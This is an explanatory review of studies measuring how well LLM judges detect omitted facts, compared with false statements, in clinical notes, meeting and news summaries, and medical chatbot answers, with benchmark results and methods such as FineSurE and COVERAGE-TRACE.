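Fox's address is at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI applications. The team carried out the study there without outside funding. Maginative's *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications* names Fox as Composo's chief executive. The company's software package returns a score and an explanation for any criterion a customer writes. According to ZenML's summary of a talk, Composo focuses particularly on healthcare. On its page *Composo*, the investor EWOR promotes the company's scoring models as an alternative to "unreliable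 LLM-as-judge".

A finding that ordinary LLM judges fail therefore suits Composo commercially. But one of the judges that did badly comes from Composo's own production evaluation. The authors disclose the conflict and have released the benchmark, the prompts and nearly all the judgements, so other researchers can check most of the results.

### Why the doctors' own notes could not be the key

To test whether a judge detects omissions, researchers need notes that they know lack a particular fact. Two public collections, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, pair transcripts of simulated consultations with notes that clinicians wrote. Researchers could treat those notes as complete and delete facts from them.

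Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 of the clinicians' notes with their transcripts. In every note, the model found at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change a reader's understanding of the patient or the patient's care. It found an average of 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. More than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. Others involved false certainty, as when a doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion" and the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

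A single model did the audit under strict instructions, and the PriMock57 notes are deliberately brief, so the audit doesn't show that all 98 notes were bad. But an evaluator who used these notes as the answer key would count a scribe's correct additions as errors and miss anything that both the scribe and the clinician left out.

The researchers instead built a key from each transcript. One model listed the facts a note should contain, and separate model calls checked that the transcript supported them and that they were clinically important. The researchers tested the method on consultations they had invented, for which they already had lists of facts. The model recovered 646 of 650 facts without seeing those lists. It also listed more facts than the human authors did, on average 42.4 per consultation compared with 24.1, so the researchers kept only the facts that a competent clinician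 would consider necessary.

A model then corrected each clinician's note to agree with the list. The corrected note, called the clean note, serves as the faultless version, although 17 of the 98 still failed the strictest check. A judge that flags a clean note may therefore occasionally be right.

### Removing a fact

Deleting a fact from a clinical note is harder than deleting a line from a poem, because doctors often repeat facts. About a third of the facts, and roughly half of the critical ones, appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts by a program or a model to remove every trace of a fact passed inspection. In most of the failures, some mention of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

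The benchmark therefore has three levels of omission. A note might record a positive Murphy's sign (pain on pressing below the right ribs, which suggests an inflamed gallbladder) under both "Examination" and "Assessment".

- In a complete removal, both mentions disappear.
- With a fragment trace, part of the information survives, such as "tender under the ribs".
- With a restatement trace, the finding disappears from "Examination", but "Assessment" still says that the positive Murphy's sign suggests gallbladder inflammation.

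The evaluation set has 293 notes with an omission: 150 with a complete removal, 86 with a fragment trace and 57 with a restatement trace. Another 202 notes contain a commission. Each faulty note is paired with its clean version, and there are 112 clean notes.

### Grading how much a missing fact matters

Fox and colleagues grade each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral, because a judge that misses a drug allergy has failed more seriously than one that misses a remark about the weather. A missing critical fact could plausibly change the patient's care or create a safety risk. A missing supporting fact weakens the record but is unlikely to change what happens next, and a missing peripheral fact has no plausible clinical consequence.

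Models disagreed about these grades until they had written definitions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which two graders agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Without a rubric, two models agreed on 66% of 171 items, which sounds respectable. But kappa was only 0.177, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 59%. Most of the disagreement ran in one direction. Of 52 items that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

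With a rubric that defined each grade and gave examples, kappa rose to 0.662, but this second comparison also used a different pair of models and a different set of 683 items. On a set closer to the original one, kappa with the rubric was between 0.50 and 0.56, still a large improvement.

Two models can agree on a grade that is too severe. Fox, a physician, graded 20 of the facts without seeing the models' grades and matched them on 14. Fox agreed with only three of the models' seven "critical" grades. A clinician from outside the team applied the same rubric to 12 findings from the companion paper and matched nine of the grades. No disagreement in either exercise was larger than one grade, so the rubric seems usable, but the models' "critical" category may be somewhat too broad.

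### Comparing two notes and flagging one

The study scores judges in two ways. The first is paired discrimination, which is how often a judge gives the faulty note a lower score than its clean counterpart, with ties counting half. If a judge scores the faulty note lower in three of ten pairs, the same in six, and higher in one, its paired discrimination is (3 + 6/2) / 10, or 0.6. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does giving every note full marks.

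The second measure compares how often the judge flags a note with an omission and how often it flags a clean one. The judge sees each note on its own, because people who use an AI scribe don't have a corrected version to compare it with. Fox and colleagues call detection usable if a judge flags faulty notes more often than clean ones by more than chance would explain, with a false-alarm rate of 10% or less.

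The main experiment tests eight judge designs, one for each combination of three two-way choices. The prompt tells the judge to check either faithfulness alone (whether the transcript supports everything in the note) or both faithfulness and completeness (whether anything important is missing). The judge answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10. The researchers ask it once, or ask it eight times and average the answers after limiting the influence of extreme ones. The judge is always OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off.

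In the table, the columns for commissions and omissions show paired discrimination. The last three columns concern omissions in single notes.

| Told to check | Answer | Times asked | Commissions | Omissions | Faulty notes flagged | Clean notes flagged | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% | 0.503 |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% | 0.512 |
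| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.549 |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.549 |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% | 0.542 |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.562 |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% | 0.573 |
| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.575 |

Across the eight designs, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The top four rows are only weak evidence that judges can't detect omissions, because those prompts never asked the judge to look for any. A judge that checks only faithfulness should give a note with a missing fact the same verdict as the paired note that includes it. The bottom four rows are the fair test, and their omission scores were still only 0.54 to 0.63.

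Even the best design correctly gave the note with the omission a lower score in only 43% of pairs. It gave both notes the same score in another 41%.

The best design scored lower on omissions that left more of the information in the note. It scored 0.690 on complete removals, 0.607 when a fragment survived and 0.526 when a restatement did. Its score was 0.634 on all omissions and 0.683 on omissions of critical facts. Excluding the restatement cases would raise the overall omission score to only about 0.66. A note that still states the fact elsewhere is arguably not deficient, and the judge would then be right to pass it. But in 55 of the 61 restatement cases that the team built, the surviving mention was under a different heading, so a doctor who looked only at the examination findings would miss it.

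One weakness of the comparison between omissions and commissions is that the researchers made all the commission pairs in an earlier round and most of the omission pairs later, by a different method. The best design scored 0.610 on the later omission pairs alone, which implies a score of about 0.68 on the earlier ones. That is still far below 0.94, so the change of method can't explain most of the gap.

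### What a 10-point difference is worth

The two designs with a yes-or-no verdict on completeness caught the most omissions, flagging 40% to 42% of the faulty notes. They also flagged 32% of the clean ones.

If 150 of 1,000 notes had an omission, about the rate in *One note in three*, a judge with the better design's rates would flag about 63 of them, along with 273 of the 850 notes without one. A doctor would have to reread all 336 flagged notes to find those 63. The same number of notes picked at random would include about 50 with an omission.

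Even that small advantage is uncertain. The team ran each design three times on the same notes and took the majority verdict for each note. The two flag rates then differed by only 1.2 to 1.7 standard errors.

The designs that gave scores flagged fewer notes but did no better. The best of them flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean notes. A different pass mark would not have fixed this, because AUC on omissions was only 0.503 to 0.575 across the eight designs.

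### Attempts to fix the judge

The table shows the effects of three of the remedies. With a single yes-or-no question, adding completeness to the prompt raised detection from 9.6% to 40.3%, but it also raised false alarms from 8.9% to 31.8%, so it mostly made the judge more likely to flag any note. Asking for a score instead of a verdict lowered both rates. Asking eight times raised paired discrimination by 0.036 on average but required up to eight times as many calls. All three changes together raised paired discrimination from 0.500 to 0.634, a small improvement that was not enough for useful detection in single notes.

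The fourth remedy was to reword the prompt. The prompt for Composo's production judge included the instruction "omissions are NOT errors", which is reasonable for a judge meant to catch false statements. Fox and colleagues tested that prompt, a version without the exclusion, and a version with an instruction to flag clinically significant omissions.

| Version | Paired discrimination on omissions | Faulty notes flagged | Clean notes flagged |
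| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As shipped | 0.518 | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Exclusion deleted | 0.505 | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Told to flag omissions | 0.556 | 25.6% | 12.1% |

Deleting the exclusion did not help. The explicit instruction nearly doubled detection compared with that version and caused no extra false alarms, so it did more than make the judge flag notes more readily. The paper calls the result unusable because the false-alarm rate of 12.1% is above its 10% limit. That limit is sensible, but it could have been set differently, and this judge separated faulty notes from clean ones by a wider margin than any of the eight designs.

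Another prompt arguably meets the paper's definition of usable detection. It was the strongest single prompt the researchers could write, with eight worked examples about omissions. It flagged 8.4% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean ones, a difference they report is larger than chance would explain. Few hospitals would want a judge that misses about eleven in twelve notes with omissions, so the definition seems too generous here.

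The fifth remedy was to improve the prompt automatically with an optimiser called GEPA. GEPA runs a prompt on training examples, has a second model read descriptions of the mistakes and write a new version, and keeps that version if the score improves. The first search produced a prompt that flagged only 2 of 22 clean notes (9.1%). On new consultations, the same prompt flagged 21.9% of clean notes and 23.0% of notes with omissions, so it could barely distinguish between them.

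A later, more careful search used 45 consultations for training, another 20 to choose the best prompt, and 47 for a final test. The winning prompt for judging whole notes beat the original by 7.3 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations. On the final 47, it led by 0.4 points, while three runs of the original prompt there differed by up to 12 points. Detection fell from 13.0% to 8.4% at the same false-alarm rate.

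Those searches tested every candidate prompt with reasoning off and a short limit on the reply. In the first search, the winning prompt included an instruction to list the important facts before checking them, but the judge had little room to do so. The failed searches show only that GEPA found no better prompt under those conditions, and the result might have been different if the judge had had more room.

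Fox and colleagues attribute the failures to the fact that an omission leaves no text for the model to examine, which is much the same explanation *AbsenceBench* gives for models' trouble with deleted lines. Their results fit that explanation, but a model would produce similar scores if it overlooked details in the transcript or applied a different standard for what a concise note may leave out.

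### Errors that physicians labelled

The team made its own faulty notes, and a model can leave clues when it inserts a falsehood. To check the results on commissions, the team ran the best of the eight designs on 300 texts from MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts in which physicians labelled the errors. Each text is either correct or contains exactly one wrong statement.

On MEDEC, the judge's paired discrimination was 0.827 and its AUC was 0.811, compared with an AUC of 0.575 for the same design on omissions. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught 51.3% of the errors. So the judge can find wrong statements that Composo didn't write, although it did less well than on those Composo wrote, where paired discrimination was 0.939. The task is somewhat different, because MEDEC has no transcripts and the judge has to recognise an error from medical knowledge and the rest of the text.

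MEDEC also gives a clear example of a judge's threshold moving. Its errors are all substitutions, so telling the judge to look for omissions as well shouldn't help it find them. With that instruction, detection rose from 87.8% to 96.8%, but false alarms also rose, from 52.8% to 72.9%. AUC stayed at about 0.80, so the higher detection rate doesn't mean the judge had improved.

Omissions have no equivalent check. MEDEC contains no omissions, and the only outside dataset with a matching task comes entirely from consultations that the benchmark already uses. Nobody outside the team has confirmed that leaving out the deleted facts would make a note deficient.

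### A different model, and real notes

The failure to detect omissions in single notes depends on the model. Fox and colleagues reran two of the eight designs with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, using identical prompts. Gemini still scored higher on commissions (0.951 and 0.961) than on omissions (0.551 and 0.683). But when asked once for a score on faithfulness and completeness, it flagged 19.9% of the notes with omissions and only 2.1% of the clean ones. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 had flagged 4.7% of the notes with omissions and 5.7% of the clean ones.

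Gemini did better still when any score below a perfect 10 counted as a flag, catching 44.9% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 9.6%. The researchers found that threshold after seeing the scores, and it works only because Gemini gave most clean notes exactly 10, so it might fail on other notes. Even so, a single plain question to a different model met the standard that all eight GPT-5.4 designs had missed. The paper's claim that nothing usable remains on single notes therefore applies only to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, and the authors themselves limit it to the model family they measured.

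The researchers can't say whether Gemini itself or its reasoning made the difference. Google's service doesn't let users turn reasoning off, so Gemini ran at the lowest reasoning setting while GPT-5.4 ran with none. They turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning to match the usual cost and speed limits of evaluation software. When they later let it reason, results improved for some prompts, but the gap between commissions and omissions didn't close.

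The best GPT-5.4 design also did better on real scribe output than on the benchmark. The team ran it on the 87 notes from *One note in three* with a verified omission and on 174 in which the panel had found no fault. It flagged 29.9% of the first group and 9.8% of the second, compared with 8.3% and 6.5% on the benchmark. But the 87 notes had 284 verified faults between them, so the judge may have been reacting to false statements in those notes rather than the omissions. The reason for a flag may not matter much to someone who only wants to know which notes to reread, but it matters for measuring omissions, which is why the benchmark puts only one fault in each note.

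Fox and colleagues also cite two studies by other teams. Dahlberg and colleagues (2026) found in three languages that a clinical judge responded about half as strongly to deletions as to modifications. Hussain and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in a study of mental-health chatbots. But they used a different task, and their measure depends on how common each kind of fault is.

### Physicians miss both kinds

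In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients in which the researchers had planted faults. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the objective errors. This is the best available comparison, and it suggests that language-model judges' greater difficulty with omissions is not simply part of reviewing a text.

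The physicians' two detection rates were close partly because they missed most of the errors as well as most of the omissions. An LLM judge can show a larger gap between the two rates just because it is better at one of the tasks. The experiment also used short messages instead of consultation notes, and the physicians had no source document to compare them with. In another study, clinicians who did have the source found 50.4% of the omissions.

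No physician has reviewed the benchmark's notes under the same conditions as the judges, so the study can't show whether a doctor would find more of the missing facts than GPT-5.4 did. Testing this would be fairly simple, and the test would also need to record how often the doctors flagged clean notes.

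## Summaries of news and meetings

Unlike a clinical note, which should keep every fact that could affect the patient's care, a summary of a news story or a long meeting should leave out most of its source. A fact missing from the summary is therefore an omission only if it belonged in the summary. Judges of these summaries have much the same trouble with omissions as judges of clinical notes, but some of this apparent trouble may be disagreement about what a summary should contain.

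### Models that criticise summaries

An early study found that models readily pointed out missing information. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise topic-based summaries, which cover one aspect of a passage. In one example, the summary says that a story about a king called Minecraft Steve takes place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

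The people who wrote critiques for the training data sorted them by type. Coverage critiques were for missing relevant information, and accuracy critiques were for errors. For part of the data, they also highlighted their evidence, using words in the summary for accuracy critiques and words in the passage for coverage critiques, since the summary had nothing to highlight for missing information.

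Saunders and colleagues then asked people to find as many faults as they could in summaries of longer passages. Those who also saw eight critiques from the model found about 50% more faults. Most of the critiques concerned coverage, and the model's help made the biggest difference there. Some summaries contained a fault that their human writers had planted and tried to hide. Participants found it 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without.

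These results don't show that the models were good at finding omissions. A summary of a few sentences leaves out most of a passage, so a model can nearly always name something missing, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the critiques people accepted were fairly unimportant. The planted faults are a better test, but the 45% combines omissions with false statements. The models had also trained on thousands of human critiques, unlike an LLM judge that gets only a prompt.

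The study also compared how well a model can detect a flaw with how well it can describe it. The model wrote two summaries, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. One used the model's estimate of whether each summary was flawed. The other used the model's written critiques, with a person judging whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. The model's estimate led to better choices, which suggests that it had some information about flaws that its critiques left out. The gap between detecting and describing flaws was about the same in larger models as in smaller ones.

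A model has to name the missing fact to point out an omission. A model with this gap might correctly rate a summary as poor without being able to identify what to add. But Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model may simply recognise the writing style of people whose summaries tend to attract criticism. The gap was also absent on addition and reading-comprehension questions, where the critiques led to better choices than the model's own estimates.

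Jan Leike co-wrote the paper, which relies on the assumption that evaluating is easier than doing. He defended that assumption later that year. The paper makes an exception for questions such as how to solve climate change, where judging an answer may require economic predictions that are themselves hard to judge.

### Counting the key facts

Researchers have since made completeness easier to measure by giving the judge a list of facts to look for. In Song, Su and colleagues' *FineSurE* (2024), the list consists of key facts, each a short statement of one important piece of information. A model reads the summary and the list, answers yes or no for each key fact, and gives the numbers of the sentences that contain it. The score is

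Completeness = |{k : (k, s) ∈ E}| / |K|

where K is the list of key facts, s is a sentence in the summary, and E is the set of matches between facts and sentences. This is recall, with the list standing in for everything that belongs in the summary.

Suppose a news story has four key facts: a council voted to close a library, the vote was 6 to 5, the library will close in March, and 4,000 residents signed a petition against the closure. A summary reads, "The council voted 6 to 5 to close the library. It will close in March. The mayor has resigned." It contains three of the four facts, so its completeness is 75%. The mayor's resignation is invented, but that doesn't lower the completeness score because FineSurE checks for false claims separately.

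The prompt for matching key facts doesn't include the article, so the judge depends entirely on the list. Song and colleagues prefer lists written by people. If no such list exists, GPT-4 can break a reference summary into as many as 16 key facts, but the list will then lack anything that summary left out.

Song and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 summaries that 25 systems wrote of news articles. People had already written key facts for the articles and marked which ones each summary contained. The next table shows how closely several ways of using GPT-4 agreed with those people about completeness. The middle column gives the correlation for individual summaries, and the last gives the correlation between rankings of the 25 systems.

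| GPT-4's task | Individual summaries | Ranking of systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate completeness from 1 to 5 | 0.301 | 0.756 |
| Rate it from 1 to 5, given the human key facts | 0.546 | 0.934 |
| Answer yes or no for each human key fact | 0.688 | 0.949 |
| Answer yes or no for each machine-written key fact | 0.571 | 0.905 |

G-Eval, the method in the first row, asks GPT-4 an open question. When it rated summaries for false claims, its ratings had a correlation of 0.841 with human judgments, compared with 0.833 for FineSurE on the same test. So without a list, GPT-4 could rate the accuracy of a news summary far better than its completeness, and the same pattern appeared with clinical notes. The comparison isn't exact, because the accuracy scores come from a different set of summaries than the completeness scores.

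Adding the key facts to the rating prompt raised the correlation from 0.301 to 0.546, and asking about each fact separately raised it to 0.688.

Part of this improvement is unrelated to detecting omissions. The human scores count how many items on the human list appear in the summary, so giving a judge that list also gives it the marking scheme. Without the list, GPT-4 might detect that the petition is missing but treat it as unimportant, which would lower the correlation as much as failing to detect it. The machine-written lists don't fully solve this problem, because both they and the human lists came from the reference summaries.

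An open rating can also be too harsh. In one example, G-Eval gave 2 out of 5 to a summary that contained eight of ten key facts. When given the list of key facts, GPT-4 found seven of those eight.

On individual key facts, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.65 between GPT-4 and the human labels and 0.66 among the people. This is good evidence that even an older model like GPT-4 can do the closed check, but these figures don't measure whether the list of key facts is complete.

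The last column of the table is useful for choosing a summariser. Even the open ratings ranked the 25 systems fairly well, because many errors cancel out when each system's score is averaged over a hundred summaries. But these rankings are little help in checking whether a particular summary has left out a decision.

### Meetings, screenplays and court decisions

People also agree fairly well about omissions once they have a list of key facts. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), three people checked each summary for key facts and for false claims. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.79 for key facts and 0.58 for false claims. The gap was small for news (0.70 and 0.67) but large for meetings (0.80 and 0.50). The annotators saw a model's suggestions in both tasks, which may have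 raised their agreement.

So checking whether a summary leaves out a given fact can be easier than checking whether its claims are true, which is the reverse of the usual case. A person can look for the fact by comparing two short pieces of text. Checking a claim about a meeting may require them to find several remarks in a transcript and work out what the speakers meant.

Drawing up a good list of key facts is harder. For *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) needed such lists for 1,800 conversations, including meetings, interviews and screenplays. Gemini 3 Pro picked out the key facts, then reviewed its list and rejected 4,759 of them. Two experts checked each rejected fact and restored it only if both considered it important. Their agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.60).

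The experts restored 1,659 facts, or 35% of those the model had rejected in its self-review. They did not review the other 25,972 facts, which made up 94% of the final lists. This procedure also did not have them look for facts that Gemini had never listed.

With these lists, the researchers had another model score summaries from 28 systems. GPT-5's summaries contained 81.7% of the key facts, and the source supported 96.4% of their statements. Most systems did worse on long conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries included 80.2% of the key facts from medical consultations but only 61.6% of those from meetings. The only instruction was "Summarize the above conversation", so the systems may have left out some facts to keep the summaries short. Even so, these summaries omitted listed facts far more often than they included unsupported statements.

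In *ARC* (2025), Elaraby and Litman measured how well models' summaries of legal opinions and other long documents covered the main arguments. Here too, every model's coverage was incomplete. Their two LLM judges gave slightly different scores but ranked the models in the same order.

*TriBench-Ko* (2026), which tests models on court work, includes a case in which a supreme court ruled that a mortgage contract was void because one party lacked the capacity to make decisions. Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary that stated this conclusion but omitted the evidence for it and the court's reply to the lower court. A reader who saw only the summary would have had little reason to suspect that anything was missing. But the example doesn't show that models are especially weak at catching omissions, because a different model accepted a summary of the same case that reversed the outcome.

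Both ways of judging completeness are still in use. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) uses FineSurE and has a model extract the key facts when people haven't supplied them. *TrueBrief* (2026) asks a judge to rate completeness from 1 to 5. It also gives the judge a human expert's summary for comparison, but the judge still has to identify for itself which facts are missing from the summary being rated.

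### Changing a fact in the source

Most of these methods check whether a fact from the source appears in the summary. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) instead changes the fact in the source and measures how the change affects a language model's predictions.

Karkehabadi and colleagues give the example of a meeting where someone says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. One summary repeats "nearly three quarters" and the other says "a large share". The researchers then change the source to say "two thirds". The first summary now conflicts with the source, so a model should assign its wording a lower probability. The second still fits, so its probability should change less.

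The model doesn't write anything in this test. It reads the source, a request for a faithful summary, and the finished summary, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to each token of the summary. They then average the logarithms:

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × Σ log p(s_t | X, s_1, …, s_(t−1))

where X is the source, S is the summary and T is its number of tokens. The sum runs over those tokens, s_1 to s_T. Dividing by T keeps long summaries from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. If X′ is the source with fact f changed, the effect of the change is

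Δ(S; f) = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

Suppose the average for the first summary falls from −2.00 to −2.10, while the second's falls from −2.05 to −2.07. The effects are 0.10 and 0.02, and the smaller effect suggests that the second summary omits the fact. Karkehabadi and colleagues reverse the sign of the effect, so that a higher score means stronger evidence of an omission. To reduce the influence of any one replacement, they average the effects of up to three (here "two thirds", "one half" and "one third").

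They tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries from QMSum, a collection in which each summary answers a question about a meeting. One summary in each pair states the target fact, and a rule-based edit removes it from the other. The facts are mostly quantities, qualifications and reasons for decisions. The next table shows the method's AUC with four small open models.

| Model | One replacement | Up to three replacements | Adjusted for paraphrase |
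| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-7B | 0.779 | 0.825 | 0.610 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.756 | 0.802 | 0.594 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.713 | 0.764 | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.764 | 0.814 | 0.624 |

With Falcon-7B and up to three replacements, the summary that stated the fact responded more strongly in 72 of the 80 pairs, a paired discrimination of 0.90.

Further tests show that the effect depends on changing the relevant part of the source. When the researchers paired each summary with a source altered for a different example, the AUC was only 0.533 to 0.553. Deleting the target fact worked about as well as a single replacement, but deleting an unrelated passage gave results close to guessing.

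The other methods did much worse on these pairs. The best of them, a DeBERTa classifier that estimated whether the summary implied the target fact, had an AUC of 0.640. The researchers also asked Qwen2.5-14B eight times whether the summary had an omission and used the share of yes answers as the score. That score had an AUC of 0.552, little better than guessing.

Even a good judge could have scored as badly on that last test, so the result isn't clear evidence of another failure on an open question. Both summaries in a pair leave out most of the meeting, so "yes, something is missing" is a defensible answer for both. The judge was given the source and the summary but apparently not the question the summary was supposed to answer, so it had little basis for deciding what belonged. COVERAGE-TRACE, by contrast, was given the fact to test. The comparison with the DeBERTa classifier is fairer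 because the classifier was also given that fact, though several of the other baselines are the researchers' own adaptations of published methods.

An automated check also found construction errors in 12 of the 80 pairs, such as replacing text inside longer words or leaving a second mention of the fact in the source. Without those pairs, the AUC is still 0.749 to 0.821, but another 16 pairs need human review. Some edits also aren't clean omissions. In one pair, "titanium" becomes "lighter alloy", which arguably alters the fact rather than omitting it. The source excerpts were at most 3,500 characters long, so the results don't show how well the method works with a full transcript.

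### Meaning and wording

A larger problem is that a model may respond to changed words even when the meaning stays the same. If the source and the summary both call a design "simple", replacing the word in the source with "straightforward" can make the summary less probable, because the two no longer share the word, even though no fact has changed. A summary that states the target fact often copies the source's wording, such as "nearly three quarters", so the test may partly detect copying.

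To correct for this, Karkehabadi and colleagues measured the effect of rewording the source without changing its meaning, then subtracted the average of that effect from the effect of changing the fact. Suppose changing the fact has an effect of 0.10 on one summary and 0.06 on another, and rewording has average effects of 0.07 and 0.03. The corrected effect is 0.03 for both summaries, so the apparent difference between them disappears.

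After this adjustment, AUC was 0.591 to 0.624. This should be compared with the single-replacement results of 0.713 to 0.779, though the comparison is inexact because four of the pairs had no usable paraphrase. The drop may also exaggerate the influence of wording, because subtracting one noisy measurement from another usually adds noise, which can lower an AUC by itself. Still, the unadjusted scores can't measure whether a summary conveys a fact, since a summary might convey it perfectly well in different words.

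The method also works better for some kinds of fact than others. With Falcon-7B and one replacement, the AUC was 0.888 for quantities but 0.719 for the reasons behind decisions, which a reader of meeting minutes may care about more. These groups contain only 20 and 24 pairs, so the difference could be partly chance.

COVERAGE-TRACE also can't search for omissions. Someone has to choose a fact, find it in the source and write plausible alternatives, and the model must then score the summary at least twice for every fact. The method needs token probabilities too, which some model providers don't make available. A user who already has a list of facts could instead ask a model whether the summary states each one, as FineSurE does. Karkehabadi and colleagues' closest test of that approach combined a yes-or-no verdict from Qwen2.5-14B with a classifier's estimate and had an AUC of 0.622. A stronger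 judge might do much better, but they didn't test one.

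## Completeness when no list says what belongs

FineSurE and COVERAGE-TRACE both start after someone has chosen the facts to look for, but often nobody has. A woman who asks a chatbot whether she can lift weights while pregnant, for example, doesn't supply a text that contains the answer. The judge has to work out what a complete answer would include before it can check whether anything is missing. It may miss a gap, or find one and misjudge how much it matters.

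### Medical chatbot answers

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges can separate complete medical answers from incomplete ones. In the paper, an answer is incomplete if an omission could lead a patient to make an unsafe decision or delay care.

Their first dataset, MedExpert, has 108 questions that clinicians wrote about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, with answers from five models. Clinicians listed the omissions in each answer and graded the possible harm as mild, moderate, severe or life-threatening. Answers counted as complete if they had no omissions or only mild ones, which left 34% incomplete.

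The second, HealthBench, contains 5,000 synthetic health conversations, of which DeLucia and colleagues used 1,281. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, for example that the answer should say iron tablets can upset the stomach. The labels are less direct than MedExpert's because GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer met the physicians' criteria. An answer counted as complete if it met at least 75% of the criteria.

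By that standard, 77% of the HealthBench answers were incomplete, even though the dataset supplies them as "ideal". Either GPT-4.1 marked harshly or the criteria and the ideal answers reflect different ideas of what belongs in an answer.

The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM-70B (a version of Llama with extra medical training) and GPT-5 Mini, so the study didn't include the strongest models of 2026. Each judge used three kinds of rubric. With the simplest, the judge decides whether the answer omits anything it shouldn't and gives one of three scores. The second has a five-point scale based on potential harm. The third is a checklist of yes-or-no criteria. The judge used the physicians' criteria on HealthBench but had to write its own for MedExpert before scoring.

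The table gives the range of AUC across the three models. "With examples" means the prompt also included graded answers and an instruction for the judge to list what a doctor would consider before looking for omissions.

| Rubric | MedExpert | HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three-point scale | 0.50–0.55 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Three-point scale, with examples | 0.52–0.56 | 0.54–0.63 |
| Five-point scale | 0.50–0.56 | 0.53–0.66 |
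| Five-point scale, with examples | 0.49–0.55 | 0.59–0.64 |
| Checklist | 0.50–0.51 | 0.85–0.93 |

On MedExpert, where the labels came directly from clinicians, the judges did little better than guessing. Apart from the checklist, the best result on HealthBench was 0.66, from GPT-5 Mini with the five-point scale. It flagged 68% of the incomplete answers, and its precision of 0.86 implies that it also flagged about 37% of the complete ones.

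DeLucia and colleagues exclude the HealthBench checklist scores of 0.85 to 0.93 because they are circular. GPT-4.1 had made the labels by applying the same criteria, so a high score mostly means that two models gave the same answers to the same closed checks. The scores still show that models agree fairly well about whether an answer contains a given item. But when models had to write the checklist themselves, their verdicts were no better than chance. Like the model-written answer keys, the checklists they wrote defined completeness poorly.

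Adding examples to the prompt raised F1 substantially in some cases. Llama's rose from 0.07 to 0.61 on HealthBench with the three-point scale, mainly because it flagged far more answers. F1 is misleading here, because a judge that flagged every HealthBench answer would score 0.87, higher than any judge without the physicians' checklist. DeLucia and colleagues say AUC stayed flat, which is roughly true overall, although in the same HealthBench comparison Llama's rose from 0.53 to 0.63 and GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

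These judges would save a clinic almost no work. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to read 90% to 92% of all answers, and they could do as well by picking answers at random.

### The same verdict for different reasons

When a judge and a clinician both rate an answer incomplete, they may have found different omissions. In the weightlifting example, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen. The judge flagged two other omissions: advice on when to stop exercising and get help, and a mention of conditions such as pre-eclampsia that make lifting risky. A developer who revised the answer using the judge's comments would leave the clinician's concern unaddressed.

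To find out how common this is, DeLucia and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini to compare the judge's and clinician's reasons in 8,725 cases where both agreed that an answer was incomplete. In 24.6% of cases, the judge's reasons included the clinician's main concern. In 45.2%, the reasons partly overlapped, and in 30.2% they were entirely different. The comparison favored the judges because a judge that listed ten unnecessary additions along with the clinician's concern still counted as a full match.

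These figures need a human comparison, which the study doesn't report. Two clinicians reading the weightlifting answer might name different omissions, and both could be right. GPT-5 Mini, which made the comparisons, was also one of the three judges, and the researchers guided it with only a small set of examples they had labelled themselves. The finding that judges can agree on a verdict but not on the reasons for it seems safe, but 24.6% could be close to what a second doctor would achieve or far below it.

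When a judge flagged an answer as incomplete but the clinician considered it complete, the cause in 50% to 81% of cases, depending on the rubric, was a gap that the clinician considered non-essential. When a judge passed an answer that the clinician considered incomplete, the judge had shown no sign of detecting the clinician's concern in 49% to 77% of cases.

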